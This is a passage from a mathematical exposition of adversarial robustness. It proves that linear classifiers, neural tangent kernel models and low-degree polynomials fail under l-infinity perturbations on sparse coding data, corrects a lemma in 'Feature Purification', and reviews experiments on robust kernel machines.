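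Call the inputs x₁, …, x_q. Their entries are at most 1 in absolute value, and each weight uᵢ affects at most one of them, so

Σⱼ |⟨u, xⱼ⟩| ≤ ‖u‖₁

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The average effect of an input on the output is therefore at most ‖u‖₁/q. An attacker who changes every coordinate by τ in the right direction moves the output by τ‖u‖₁. If qτ is large, this is much more than the average effect of an input, and at most a fraction 1/(qτ) of inputs have an effect as large as the shift.

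Now let the attacker choose the direction of the shift δ so that it has the same sign as the intercept b. For all the other inputs, f(x + δ) and f(−x + δ) both have that sign, because ⟨u, x⟩ is too small to reverse it. The labels of x and −x are opposite, so the classifier is wrong on one of them. The two are equally likely, which gives

robust error ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/(qτ)) − O(1/√k).

The last term again allows for ties.

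When q is of order d/k, the bound approaches one half at any radius much larger than k/d. Because k is less than √d, k/d is smaller than the radius of 1/√d that follows from the ℓ2 bound.

In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and k = 25, each input has 25 entries equal to 0.2 or −0.2. Randomly dividing the coordinates into 400 groups of 25 gives 400 inputs with disjoint supports. Their effects add up to at most 0.2‖u‖₁, so the average effect is at most ‖u‖₁/2000. At ℓ∞ radius 0.005, the attacker's shift is 0.005‖u‖₁, ten times this bound. At least 90% of inputs therefore have an effect smaller than the shift, and every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 45%. The thresholded classifier has zero robust error at this radius because its smallest margin is 0.2, since 25 is odd, and the attacker can shift its output by at most 25 × 0.005 = 0.125.

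### Why a random neuron cannot act as a threshold

The NTK functions contain thresholds, but they still fail like linear functions because those thresholds apply to random combinations of the input's entries.

Suppose the entries of wᵢ have variance 1. (This is only a choice of units, since multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by the same positive number leaves the gate unchanged.) An input has length about 1, so ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ is typically of order 1. If the attacker adds noise of size about τ to every coordinate, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ changes by about τ√d. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, the change is about 5, so the gate depends much more on the noise than on the input.

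A neuron whose weight is a single hidden direction is much more robust, since the attacker can change its pre-activation by only 0.05. In the worked example, that is too little to move a coefficient across the threshold of 0.1. Feature learning could produce such a neuron, but in the NTK the weights inside the gates stay random.

This intuition isn't a proof, because even if every gate is unreliable, the errors could cancel in a sum over d^C gates for a clever choice of the vᵢ. *Feature Purification* rules this out in Lemmas G.2 to G.5, though the last one needs some repair.

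### Noise smooths the gates

The attacker's perturbation is the sum of a shift δ and random noise ρ. Each has entries of size at most τ, so the perturbation's entries have size at most 2τ. A slightly smaller c₆ absorbs the factor of 2.

Let the entries of ρ be independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ = τ/log d. The chance that any entry exceeds τ shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/d, so the attacker can ignore this case. Define the smoothed function

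p̃(y) = average of p(y + ρ) over the noise.

Since p̃(y) is an average of p(y + ρ) over ρ, if p̃(y) is clearly positive, then p(y + ρ) must be positive for at least one allowed ρ. The attacker knows the model and can pick that ρ. To show that an attack succeeds, it is therefore enough to find a shift δ for which p̃(x + δ) has the wrong sign.

For a single neuron, let s = ⟨wᵢ, y⟩. The noise adds to s a Gaussian term with standard deviation Sᵢ = σ‖wᵢ‖, which is close to σ√d. The indicator 1[s ≥ bᵢ] jumps from 0 to 1 at bᵢ, but its average over the noise is N((s − bᵢ)/Sᵢ), where N is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This average rises gradually over a distance of order Sᵢ. Up to a logarithmic factor, Sᵢ is τ√d, which is much larger than the signal if c₆ is below one half. The average is therefore almost flat over the whole range of values that unperturbed inputs produce.

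The noise also enters the factor ⟨vᵢ, y + ρ⟩, where it is correlated with the noise in the gate. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussians, gives the extra term that results from this correlation. The term changes only the component of vᵢ along wᵢ, so the formulas below keep the same form.

### The smoothed function is close to a polynomial

N is a smooth function, so it has a Taylor series. Suppose that bᵢ lies between 1 and some power of log d, which is roughly the range where a gate is open for some of the data and closed for the rest. The smoothed gate is then

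c₀ + c₂ (s/Sᵢ)² + c₄ (s/Sᵢ)⁴ + …

with only even powers, because the gate has the same value at s and −s. Multiplying by the linear factor and adding up the neurons gives

p̃(y) = Σₙ Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾, y⟩ · (⟨wᵢ, y⟩/Sᵢ)ⁿ, n = 0, 2, 4, …

where vᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is vᵢ multiplied by cₙ, with the correction from Stein's lemma. The terms for a given n form a polynomial of degree n + 1 in the entries of y.

The original gate equals 1 except when |s| < bᵢ, and that interval is much shorter than Sᵢ, so averaging over the noise makes the gate nearly constant, with c₀ close to 1 and the other coefficients small. Unless the vectors vᵢ nearly cancel, p̃(y) is therefore almost the linear function ⟨Σᵢvᵢ, y⟩, and the argument for linear classifiers applies. If they nearly cancel, the higher terms determine the sign of p̃(y). These terms can be very small, but each neuron's higher coefficients are at least a fixed power of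 1/d times the length of vᵢ.

If the attacker's shift keeps |⟨wᵢ, y⟩|/Sᵢ at about d^(−1/4) or less for every neuron, the series converges quickly, because each neuron's contribution shrinks by a factor of about d^(−1/2) from n to n + 2. The terms up to some fixed n = R form a polynomial P of degree D = R + 1, and the remaining tail is small.

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues had found a similar restriction on how well two-layer NTK models can approximate a target function on inputs that no attacker has changed. With unlimited training data and a number of neurons between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), slightly away from both ends, such a model effectively fits a polynomial of degree ℓ + 1. In the robustness proof, the noise makes the model close to a polynomial for any choice of the vᵢ.

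### A term that cannot cancel

The tail is small compared with the lengths of the vᵢ, but P might be even smaller if the neurons' contributions cancel in every low-degree term. They can cancel in the degree-n term when n is small. The function ⟨wᵢ, y⟩ⁿ depends on the products of n entries of wᵢ, and there are at most dⁿ of these products. If there are more than dⁿ neurons, the functions are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is zero everywhere.

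For larger n, random weights prevent this. Write wᵢ^⊗n for the list of all dⁿ products of n entries of wᵢ. The inner product of two such lists is

⟨wᵢ^⊗n, wⱼ^⊗n⟩ = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ⁿ.

Two independent Gaussian vectors in d dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The cosine between their lists is therefore about d^(−n/2). With m ≤ d^C neurons, the total overlap between different neurons is negligible once n is large enough.

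Each neuron contributes ⟨vᵢ, y⟩⟨wᵢ, y⟩ⁿ, and the coefficient vector vᵢ can point along another neuron's weight vector. The overlap between the two neurons can then lose one factor of 1/√d, so the requirement becomes n > 2C + 1. For example, if m = d², then n = 6 is enough, because the overlap between two neurons is at most about d^(−2.5), and d² of them add up to at most about d^(−0.5).

So for some fixed even n, the squared size of the combined coefficients is at least a constant times the sum of the neurons' separate squared sizes. Let T be the term with these combined coefficients, and let r = n + 1 be its degree. T vanishes only when every vᵢ is zero.

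### A shift that outweighs the input

A polynomial with large coefficients need not be large at a given point, so the attacker needs a shift at which T is large, and can choose it at random. Let g be a vector of d independent standard Gaussians. The average of T(g)² is at least a constant times the squared size of T's coefficients. *Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Recovering Low-Rank Tensors from Symmetric Rank-One Measurements* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a more general class of random vectors. According to *A Structure Theorem for Poorly Anticoncentrated Gaussian Chaoses* (2012), a degree-r polynomial of Gaussians is at least half its root-mean-square value with probability at least 9^(−r)/2. This probability is small but doesn't depend on d, and the attacker needs only one good shift.

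Every term of T has degree exactly r, so for a shift with entries of order τ,

T(τg) = τʳ · T(g).

The factor printed in Lemma G.5 as 1/τʳ should be τʳ. Since τ is less than 1, the printed factor would make the term grow as the attacker gets weaker, which is impossible for a homogeneous polynomial.

The lemma's proof also uses a shift larger than the lemma's conditions allow. If the entries of the shift are of order τ, then ⟨wᵢ, δ⟩ is of order τ√d, as large as the effect of the noise. The lemma allows only about τd^(1/4), the bound needed for the Taylor series to converge quickly. Multiplying the shift by d^(−1/4) brings it within this bound, but shrinks T by a further factor of d^(−r/4).

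The other terms of P might cancel T at this shift. The attacker can avoid this by using only part of the shift, θδ, with θ between 0 and 1. Along these points, P is a polynomial in θ, and T(δ) is its coefficient of θʳ. A polynomial of fixed degree with one large coefficient must be large somewhere on that interval.

The last step compares P's value at the shift with the change that an input causes. The proof considers all shifts δ with entries of at most τ and with |⟨wᵢ, δ⟩| at most τd^(1/4) times a power of log d for every neuron i. Let δ* be the shift in this set that maximizes |P|, and let A be that maximum. P depends on the model and not on the input, so δ* is the same for every input.

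Now take q = d^(1/4) inputs with disjoint supports and look at

P(δ* + τ·(s₁x₁ + … + s_q x_q)), with every sⱼ between −1 and 1.

The added vector belongs to the same set of shifts. Its entries are at most τ because the supports are disjoint. Each input changes ⟨wᵢ, ·⟩ by an amount of order 1, up to logarithms, so q inputs, each multiplied by τ, change it by at most about τd^(1/4). The sum of two shifts from the set is at most twice as large as the set allows, and a polynomial of degree D can grow by only a constant factor over that distance. So P, as a function of s₁, …, s_q, stays below a constant times A on the whole cube.

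An unscaled input xⱼ corresponds to sⱼ = 1/τ with the other variables at zero. This point lies outside the cube, but a polynomial that is bounded on the cube can't grow too fast beyond it. For a linear function, the absolute slopes in the q directions add up to at most its maximum on the cube. For a polynomial of degree D, the same is true of the coefficients of sⱼ, of sⱼ², and so on up to sⱼᴰ, apart from constant factors. Moving from 1 to 1/τ multiplies these terms by at most τ^(−D). Therefore

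Σⱼ |P(δ* + xⱼ) − P(δ*)| ≤ C_D · τ^(−D) · A

where the constant C_D depends only on D. For D = 1 this is the earlier inequality for linear functions, apart from the constant, since A is then τ‖u‖₁. A negative power of τ does belong in the proof, but as a limit on how much the inputs can change P.

Dividing by q gives an average change of at most C_D · d^(c₆D − 1/4) · A. If c₆ is less than 1/(4D), this is a vanishing fraction of A. So for nearly all inputs x, adding either x or −x to δ* changes P by less than A/4.

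### The tail and the failing pairs

The part of the series beyond R still has to be smaller than A. Let V be the combined length of all the vᵢ, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Up to logarithms, the tail is at most

V · √(md) · d^(−R/4).

The lower bound on A is V times a power of 1/d whose exponent depends on C and n but not on R. Taking R large enough makes the tail as small as needed compared with A.

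The argument still holds with the corrected Lemma G.5. Replacing 1/τʳ by τʳ lowers the bound on A by a factor of τ^(2r), which is larger than d^(−1/2) because r ≤ D and c₆ < 1/(4D). Taking a few more terms of the series compensates for this. Shrinking the shift introduces a factor of d^(−r/4), which also requires only a larger R. The choice of constants is not circular, because C determines n, C and n determine R, and R determines how small c₆ must be. The repairs make c₆ smaller, but any positive c₆ is enough for the theorem.

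For nearly every input x, p̃(x + δ*) and p̃(−x + δ*) therefore have the same sign as P(δ*). For each input, the attacker can find an allowed perturbation that produces this sign, which is the wrong label for one of the two. The robust error is thus at least (1 − o(1))/2, as Theorem G.1 states. The lower limit on k ensures that k grows with d, so ties between the two labels become rare. The upper limit leaves enough room for inputs with disjoint supports.

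This argument proves more than the theorem claims for the function with the plus sign. For this function, p(−x) = −p(x), so the attacker can use −δ* instead and get the opposite answer on both inputs. The attack therefore succeeds on nearly every input, and the robust error is 1 − o(1). For models with a constant term, one half is the best possible bound, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time under any attack.

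### Constant-degree polynomials

Corollary 5.7 of *Feature Purification* extends the lower bound to polynomials of constant degree. This is plausible because the result of Ghorbani and colleagues suggests that an NTK with enough random neurons can reproduce low-degree polynomials. A polynomial of degree D has on the order of d^D coefficients, so a polynomial number of neurons should be enough.

However, containment alone doesn't quite prove the corollary, because the NTK of this symmetric network contains only odd functions, those with p(−x) = −p(x). A general polynomial can also have a constant term and other terms of even degree.

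The comparison between δ* and the inputs covers these polynomials too, because it never used the fact that P is odd. For a polynomial, the attacker doesn't need noise, a Taylor series or random weights. Let δ* be the shift of ℓ∞ size at most τ at which |P| is largest. For q inputs with disjoint supports, the same inequality holds:

Σⱼ |P(δ* + xⱼ) − P(δ*)| ≤ C_D · τ^(−D) · |P(δ*)|.

If q is much larger than τ^(−D), most inputs change P by much less than |P(δ*)|. Then x + δ* and −x + δ* get the same answer, and one answer is wrong. There is no longer any limit on ⟨wᵢ, δ⟩, so q can be as large as a constant times d/k. Every polynomial of degree D therefore has robust error at least (1 − o(1))/2 at any ℓ∞ radius much larger than

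(k/d)^(1/D).

For D = 1 this radius is k/d, the same as for linear classifiers. It grows with the degree, so the bound gets weaker. If k = d^0.1, linear classifiers fail at radii above d^(−0.9) and cubic polynomials at radii above d^(−0.3). The thresholded classifier withstands perturbations of any radius well below 1/k = d^(−0.1).

A higher degree gives some protection, as the cubic in the worked example did. In the polynomial Σᵢ w*ᵢxᵢᴰ with D odd, an attacker who changes the inactive coordinates by τ shifts the output by about dτᴰ, which reaches 1 only at τ = d^(−1/D).

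### Threshold degree and its robust version

The threshold degree of a function with two possible values is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign matches the function's value on every input. According to *The intersection of two halfspaces has high threshold degree* (2009), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert began the formal study of this quantity in 1969. Functions with a low threshold degree are easy to learn because linear programming can efficiently find a suitable polynomial from examples, whatever distribution they come from.

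*Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) proves that almost all Boolean functions of n bits have a threshold degree of n/2, or one of the two nearest whole numbers if n is odd. The result settled a conjecture that James Aspnes and colleagues made in 1991. The label in the sparse coding model has a threshold degree of only 1, because a linear function matches it on every noiseless input.

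Threshold degree thus does not predict that low-degree polynomials will fail under attack on this data. The robust threshold degree at radius τ is more informative. It is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign stays correct for every allowed perturbation of every input. If k = d^κ and τ = d^(−c), the bound for polynomials rules out every degree below (1 − κ)/c when d is large. For example, when k = d^0.1 and τ = d^(−0.15), the robust threshold degree is at least 6, while the ordinary threshold degree is 1.

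There is also an upper bound on the robust degree when τ is well below 1/k. A polynomial in one variable can approximate the threshold by staying close to 0 for inactive coefficients and close to 1 for active ones. The gap between the two groups is about 1/√k, and the errors must be well below 1/d so that their sum over the d coordinates stays small. A polynomial of degree O(√k · log d) achieves this. Multiplying it by the coefficient and summing over the coordinates with weights w*ᵢ gives a polynomial whose sign is robust on nearly every input. The exceptions are inputs whose margin is so small that the thresholded classifier fails on them too. These bounds don't show whether the true robust degree is nearer to the lower bound or the upper one.

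Quantum-computing theorists have studied a related problem for functions of bits. Their polynomials must approximate the function's value, not just its sign, even when the input bits are slightly off from 0 and 1. *Classical lower bounds from quantum upper bounds* (2018) notes that every polynomial in n bits that is linear in each variable tolerates errors up to about 1/n. This isn't enough when n is very large. The linear classifier with weights w* fails at a similar scale.

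*Robust Polynomials and Quantum Algorithms* shows how to make such polynomials more tolerant of noise. One method replaces each variable with an "amplification polynomial", which moves a noisy bit back towards 0 or 1. A polynomial of degree D that approximates a function of bits can be made robust by raising its degree by a factor of O(log D). The approximate threshold for sparse data uses the same idea but has a higher degree, because the smallest active coefficients are only 1/√k away from zero, while the two values of a bit are 1 apart.

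Robust threshold degree also matters for learning algorithms. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) studies how to learn classifiers of the form sign(p(x)) that resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Its guarantees assume that the class of polynomials contains a perfectly robust classifier. On the sparse coding data, a class of polynomials of degree below the robust threshold degree contains no such classifier.

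## Where the kernel lower bound applies, and kernels that are robust

The kernel's lower bound shows an advantage for the network only if the network is robust at a radius that defeats the kernel. For ℓ∞ attacks, *Feature Purification* guarantees that adversarial training makes the network robust up to a radius of about k^(−1.75). Theorem G.1 shows that the neural tangent kernel fails at radius d^(−c₆). Together they prove a gap if

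k^(−1.75) > d^(−c₆), or equivalently k < d^(c₆/1.75).

Because c₆ is tiny, this condition holds only for extremely sparse data in an enormous number of dimensions. When it doesn't hold, the theorem does not rule out robust kernels, and researchers have found some in experiments.

### How far the proved gap extends

The proof of Theorem G.1 requires c₆ to be at most 1/(100,000(C + 1)), where d^C is the largest width allowed. The network has d^(1+c₀) neurons for some small c₀, so C can be close to 1, and c₆ is then at most about 1/200,000. k must therefore be below d^0.0000029. Even for k = 2, d must be above 2^350,000, which has more than 105,000 digits.

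For any realistic d, the radius at which the kernel provably fails is almost 1. At d = 10,000 it is at least 0.99995. No hidden coefficient is larger than 1, so if M is the identity, an attacker with this radius can erase almost all of the input, and no classifier could be robust. The theorem is therefore informative only in the limit of very large d.

Allen-Zhu and Li did not optimise these constants. Their proof keeps at least 10,000(C + 1) terms of the Taylor series, far more than the argument seems to need. A rough recount, ignoring logarithmic factors, suggests that a polynomial of degree 9 is enough for widths near d and that c₆ could be about 1/40. Then k = 2 would require d above 2^70, and k could be as large as d^0.014.

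The small constants also have to be chosen in the right order. The constant c₀ sets the network's width, but it also lowers the radius that the network provably withstands. When M is the identity, the full guarantee is k^(−1.75) · d^(−c₀), so the exact condition for a gap is

k < d^((c₆ − c₀)/1.75),

which is possible only if c₀ is smaller than c₆. A third constant, c₁, sets the smallest k that the network's theorem covers, d^(c₁), and is smaller than c₀. Choosing c₀ below c₆/2.75 leaves room for a suitable k. The choice is not circular, because c₆ depends only on C and c₀ can be fixed afterwards.

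The numerical illustration in *Feature Purification* uses c₀ = 0.00001, which is twice the largest possible c₆, so with these numbers there is no proved gap for any k. Reducing c₀ creates another problem, because one step in the network's proof requires d^(c₀) to be at least about log d. For c₀ below c₆/2.75, this happens only when d exceeds roughly 2^12,000,000.

At k = d^0.36, the paper's main example for ℓ2 attacks, the network is guaranteed to be robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to about d^(−0.63). The proof that the kernel fails covers only perturbations of size d^(−0.000005) or larger. These theorems therefore leave open whether the kernel is as robust as the network at this k.

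The direct argument for polynomials gives much better bounds. A polynomial of degree D fails at ℓ∞ radii well above (k/d)^(1/D). This threshold is below the radius guaranteed for the network whenever k is below d^(1/(1 + 1.75D)), if we ignore constants, logarithms and the factor d^(c₀).

| Model | Provably fails at ℓ∞ radii above | Proved gap for k below |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | k/d | d^0.364 |
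| Polynomial of degree 2 | (k/d)^(1/2) | d^0.222 |
| Polynomial of degree 3 | (k/d)^(1/3) | d^0.160 |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | (k/d)^(1/5) | d^0.103 |
| NTK with width near d | d^(−0.000005) | d^0.0000029 |

At k = d^0.36, there is a proved but narrow gap between linear classifiers and the network. Linear classifiers fail at perturbation radii above d^(−0.64), while the network is robust at radius d^(−0.63). The two radii differ by a factor of d^0.01, which is about 1.1 when d is 10,000.

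The paper proves its three main claims for the same data only for some classifiers and some values of k. The formal theorem that clean training gives a vulnerable network applies only when k is above about d^0.333. The main text states the ℓ∞ version for much smaller k, but the appendix doesn't prove it. For linear classifiers, all three claims hold in ℓ∞ when k is between about d^0.334 and d^0.363: clean training gives a vulnerable network, adversarial training gives a robust one, and every linear classifier fails. For the NTK and for polynomials of degree 2 or more, the paper doesn't prove all three claims for any single value of k.

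### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem G.1 is about ℓ∞ attacks and does not cover ℓ2 attacks of a reasonable size, although two sentences at the end of its proof describe the attack as ℓ2. A perturbation with entries of size d^(−c₆) can have an ℓ2 length of d^(1/2 − c₆), while the input's length is about 1. The random noise in the proof is nearly that long. In ℓ2, linear classifiers fail at radii of order 1/√d, but *Feature Purification* gives no similar ℓ2 bound for the NTK.

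The theorem also requires the width to be at most d^C. As C grows, c₆ shrinks towards zero, so the theorem gives no bound for the infinite-width kernel as a whole. It still limits any function of that kernel whose coefficients are at most polynomially large and whose output on attacked inputs stays at least an inverse polynomial away from zero. Randomly sampling neurons gives a kernel model of polynomial width that approximates such a function closely enough to classify those inputs the same way, and the theorem applies to this model at the radius for its width. A function of the infinite-width kernel can therefore avoid the bound only if its coefficients are more than polynomially large relative to its output.

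Other kernels are outside the theorem altogether. Two common ones are the Gaussian and Laplace kernels,

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)) and K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖/s),

where s is a length scale. Both measure similarity by distance. Their features are not linear functions of the input multiplied by random gates, and the proof depends on that form.

The proof also requires the weights inside the gates to be independent Gaussians, as they are before training. If training instead aligns each neuron with a hidden direction, so that wᵢ = Mᵢ, and the threshold is 1/(2√k), then choosing vᵢ = w*ᵢMᵢ in the NTK formula gives exactly the thresholded classifier that discards small coefficients. This classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of any radius well below 1/√k. The linearised model therefore fails because its gates are random.

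### Robust training with a nearly fixed kernel

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training can reach a low robust loss even when the network is so wide that it behaves like its NTK. This seems to contradict the lower bound. The robust loss is the average loss when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each training input.

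The first step of their argument is about optimisation. Near the starting weights, the network's output is almost linear in the weights. For any fixed set of perturbed inputs, the loss is then nearly a convex function of the weights, and gradient descent can minimise it. The difficulty is that the attack produces new inputs in every round. Training therefore faces a sequence of different losses L₁, …, L_T. The theory of online learning deals with this situation, and it shows that, with enough rounds,

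average of Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ min over θ of the average of Lₜ(θ) + ε ≤ min over θ of L_rob(θ) + ε.

Here θₜ denotes the weights in round t, and L_rob is the robust loss. The second inequality holds because the attack in each round can't produce a higher loss than the worst allowed perturbation.

The second step shows that the right-hand side is small. A wide enough NTK can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. If the allowed perturbations never turn a training input into one with the opposite label, some continuous function gives the right answer throughout the region around each training input. Some setting of the kernel's coefficients approximates this function.

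Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that the result of Gao and colleagues needs a width exponential in the input dimension, whereas Theorem G.1 allows a width of only d^C.

The two results also measure robustness differently. Gao and colleagues bound the loss on a finite training set, which does not establish robustness on new inputs. Their bound is for the attack used in training, so it covers every perturbation only if that attack finds the worst one. Theorem G.1 concerns the probability of error on a new input when the attacker may use any perturbation within the radius.

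The lower bound also applies to large training sets, so the finite training set does not explain the difference by itself. The published proof compares √d inputs that have no active coordinates in common, but about d^(1/4) are enough. Two random inputs share on the order of k²/d active coordinates on average. A set of d^(1/4) inputs has about √d/2 pairs, so if k is well below d^(1/4), random training inputs almost never overlap. The attacker can then make the kernel give the same answer on nearly all of them, and about half of these answers are wrong. Any kernel of the type in Theorem G.1 that is robust at radius d^(−c₆) on a training set of at least about d^(1/4) inputs must therefore be wider than d^C.

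Zhang and colleagues proved a version for ReLU networks of polynomial width. Their result is also consistent with the lower bound, because their perturbations are shorter in ℓ2 length than the distance between training inputs, while the ℓ∞ perturbations in Theorem G.1 can be much longer than the inputs themselves.

### Vulnerability under lazy training

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* that two-layer ReLU networks trained in the lazy regime remain vulnerable to a single gradient step on the input. In this regime, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the linear approximation remains accurate. For inputs of length 1, the step has an ℓ2 length of order 1/√d.

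A calculation shows why. Consider the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

with each aᵢ equal to 1 or −1 at random and each wᵢ a standard Gaussian vector. At an input of length 1, each ReLU's output is of order 1. The random signs mostly cancel, so f(x) is also of order 1. Its gradient with respect to the input is

(1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ · 1[⟨wᵢ, x⟩ ≥ 0] · wᵢ.

Every entry of this gradient is of order 1, so its length is of order √d. A step of length 1/√d in the right direction therefore changes the output by a constant amount, which flips its sign if the constant is large enough.

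Lazy training doesn't remove this gradient. If each wᵢ moves by at most C₀/√m for some constant C₀, the output at x changes by at most C₀. The gradient also changes by at most about C₀, apart from a small effect from neurons that switch on or off, and this change is too small to cancel a gradient of length √d.

This result covers ℓ2 attacks, which Theorem G.1 leaves out, and it doesn't need sparse data. But it restricts how far the weights may move, whereas Theorem G.1 allows arbitrarily large coefficients vᵢ. This restriction also makes the result compatible with the work of Gao and colleagues. To cancel the random gradient, the weights would each have to move by at least about √d/√m, and Gao and colleagues let the permitted distance depend on the data.

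Experiments on images have also found that networks in this regime are easy to attack. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, trained wide two-layer networks with a small learning rate on handwritten digits and on photographs of cars and aeroplanes. For such networks, the infinite-width NTK gives a formula for the trained model's output. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can apply the fast gradient sign method to this formula without knowing the trained weights. The formula's gradients closely matched the real network's throughout training. The resulting attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks on the network itself, and eventually drove it to 0%. Theorem G.1 does not cover this result, because the kernel has infinite width and the images do not follow the sparse coding model.

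Tsilivis and Kempe then split the kernel's prediction into parts, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and training learns these first. Many of the parts learned later predicted the label well on unperturbed images but failed under attack. Keeping only the robust parts did not produce a useful robust classifier, because whenever the classifier was accurate enough to be useful, it was no longer robust.

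### Kernel machines that outperform networks

Other kernels have done much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel models with neural networks on eight datasets. Its main experiments used three sets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). They also used two harder sets of colour images, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), and three tables of non-image data.

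The basic model was

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and K is usually a Gaussian or Laplace kernel. Training chose the αᵢ by one of three methods: ridge regression, a support vector machine or logistic regression. The networks were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet and, for one comparison, a much larger convolutional network. For every type of model, Yadav and colleagues selected the version with the best accuracy on unperturbed validation data, so they did not tune the kernels for robustness.

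They attacked each model with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, using projected gradient descent and a stronger version that adapts its step size, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. On the three greyscale datasets, the kernel models generally lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained on clean data as the perturbation radius grew. In some cases the difference in accuracy reached 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 points with two.

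The most striking results are on KMNIST at ℓ∞ radius 40/255 (about 0.16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), where logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel still classified 73.4% of images correctly. LeNet's accuracy was 28.0% and the fully connected network's was 20.1%, even though both were adversarially trained.

The kernel cannot be the whole explanation, because with the same type of kernel, ridge regression kept only 12.5% accuracy and the support vector machine 16.2%. Logistic regression was also less accurate than almost all the other models on unperturbed images. One possible reason is that its training relied more on the leading eigenvectors, which were the robust ones in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments. Yadav and colleagues did not test this, and suggest instead that the kernels may have a flatter loss around each input.

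The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the radius used in training. The FashionMNIST networks were trained against perturbations of size 8/255, and a network that learns to resist small perturbations may well fail against much larger ones. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues withstood most attacks at a radius of 0.3, though on an easier dataset, so adversarial training can produce much more robust networks than the ones compared here.

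Yadav and colleagues also measured robustness one image at a time. They took 388 FashionMNIST test images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation of each. For the median image, kernel logistic regression needed a larger perturbation than either adversarially trained network, so its advantage can't be due to a small group of very robust images.

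These results would be misleading if the kernels only seemed robust because their gradients were uninformative. An attack that follows the gradient can then fail even though a successful perturbation exists, a problem known as gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues checked for this with an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points, and found no hidden weakness in ordinary kernel machines.

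Random-feature models replace the kernel with a finite list of random features, and training adjusts only the coefficients. With Laplace random features, the new attack reduced accuracy substantially more than the gradient attacks had, so the original figures had overstated the robustness of these models. This is probably because Laplace features draw their frequencies from a very heavy-tailed distribution, so some oscillate extremely fast. The new attack did not reveal the same problem with Gaussian random features, and their robustness improved steadily as their number grew from 10,000 to 60,000.

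That improvement is surprising because Hassani and Javanmard (2024) had analysed regression with random features and concluded that too many parameters make adversarially trained models less robust. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the analysis is too pessimistic because it assumes that the features have no preferred direction.

Results on the harder image datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues' detailed comparison doesn't fully support their summary that the kernels are consistently more robust than both types of network. The kernels beat the fully connected network in four of five randomly chosen two-class problems, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernels in ℓ2 and more robust in ℓ∞. So it isn't clear whether the kernels' large advantages on simple greyscale images would carry over to harder problems.

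According to Yadav and colleagues, a 2021 thesis by T. T. Wang found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Han and Rubinstein (2017) found that carefully reducing a Gaussian kernel's smoothness made it substantially more robust. Tuning also mattered in the new experiments, where less smooth kernels and shorter length scales were more robust.

There is a plausible link between this pattern and the lower bounds. The Gaussian kernel can be expanded as

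exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)) = exp(−(‖x‖² + ‖x′‖²)/(2s²)) · Σₙ (⟨x, x′⟩/s²)ⁿ / n!

If the length scale s is large compared with the inputs, the terms with small n dominate, so the model is close to a low-degree polynomial unless the coefficients αᵢ are very large. If s is small, high powers matter and the model can respond to each region of the data separately, so the bound for constant-degree polynomials no longer constrains it much. This argument is only a heuristic, because nobody has proved a matching bound for Gaussian kernels on the sparse coding data.

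Theorem G.1 covers none of the kernels in these experiments. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels have different features from the NTK. The Gaussian random-feature models are the closest, since their features stay random during training, but they lack the gates in the theorem. The images don't follow the sparse coding model either. Even if they did, the theorem wouldn't help at this size, because for greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels (784 dimensions) the provable failure radius would be at least 0.99997, compared with 0.16 in the KMNIST test.

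The experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they rule out a broader reading of it. They show that a model with fixed features can be more robust than a network that learns its features, at least when the network is trained only on clean examples.

### How adversarial training changes the kernel

One can compute a tangent kernel at any point during training by differentiating the network at its current weights. If θₜ is the setting of the weights at time t, the kernel is

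Kₜ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θₜ), ∇f(x′; θₜ)⟩

with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. When features change, this kernel changes too. Tsilivis and Kempe followed it in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once during clean training and once during adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They repeated the experiment on handwritten digits and observed similar behaviour.

To separate rotation from growth, they treated each matrix of kernel values as a long vector and measured

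distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

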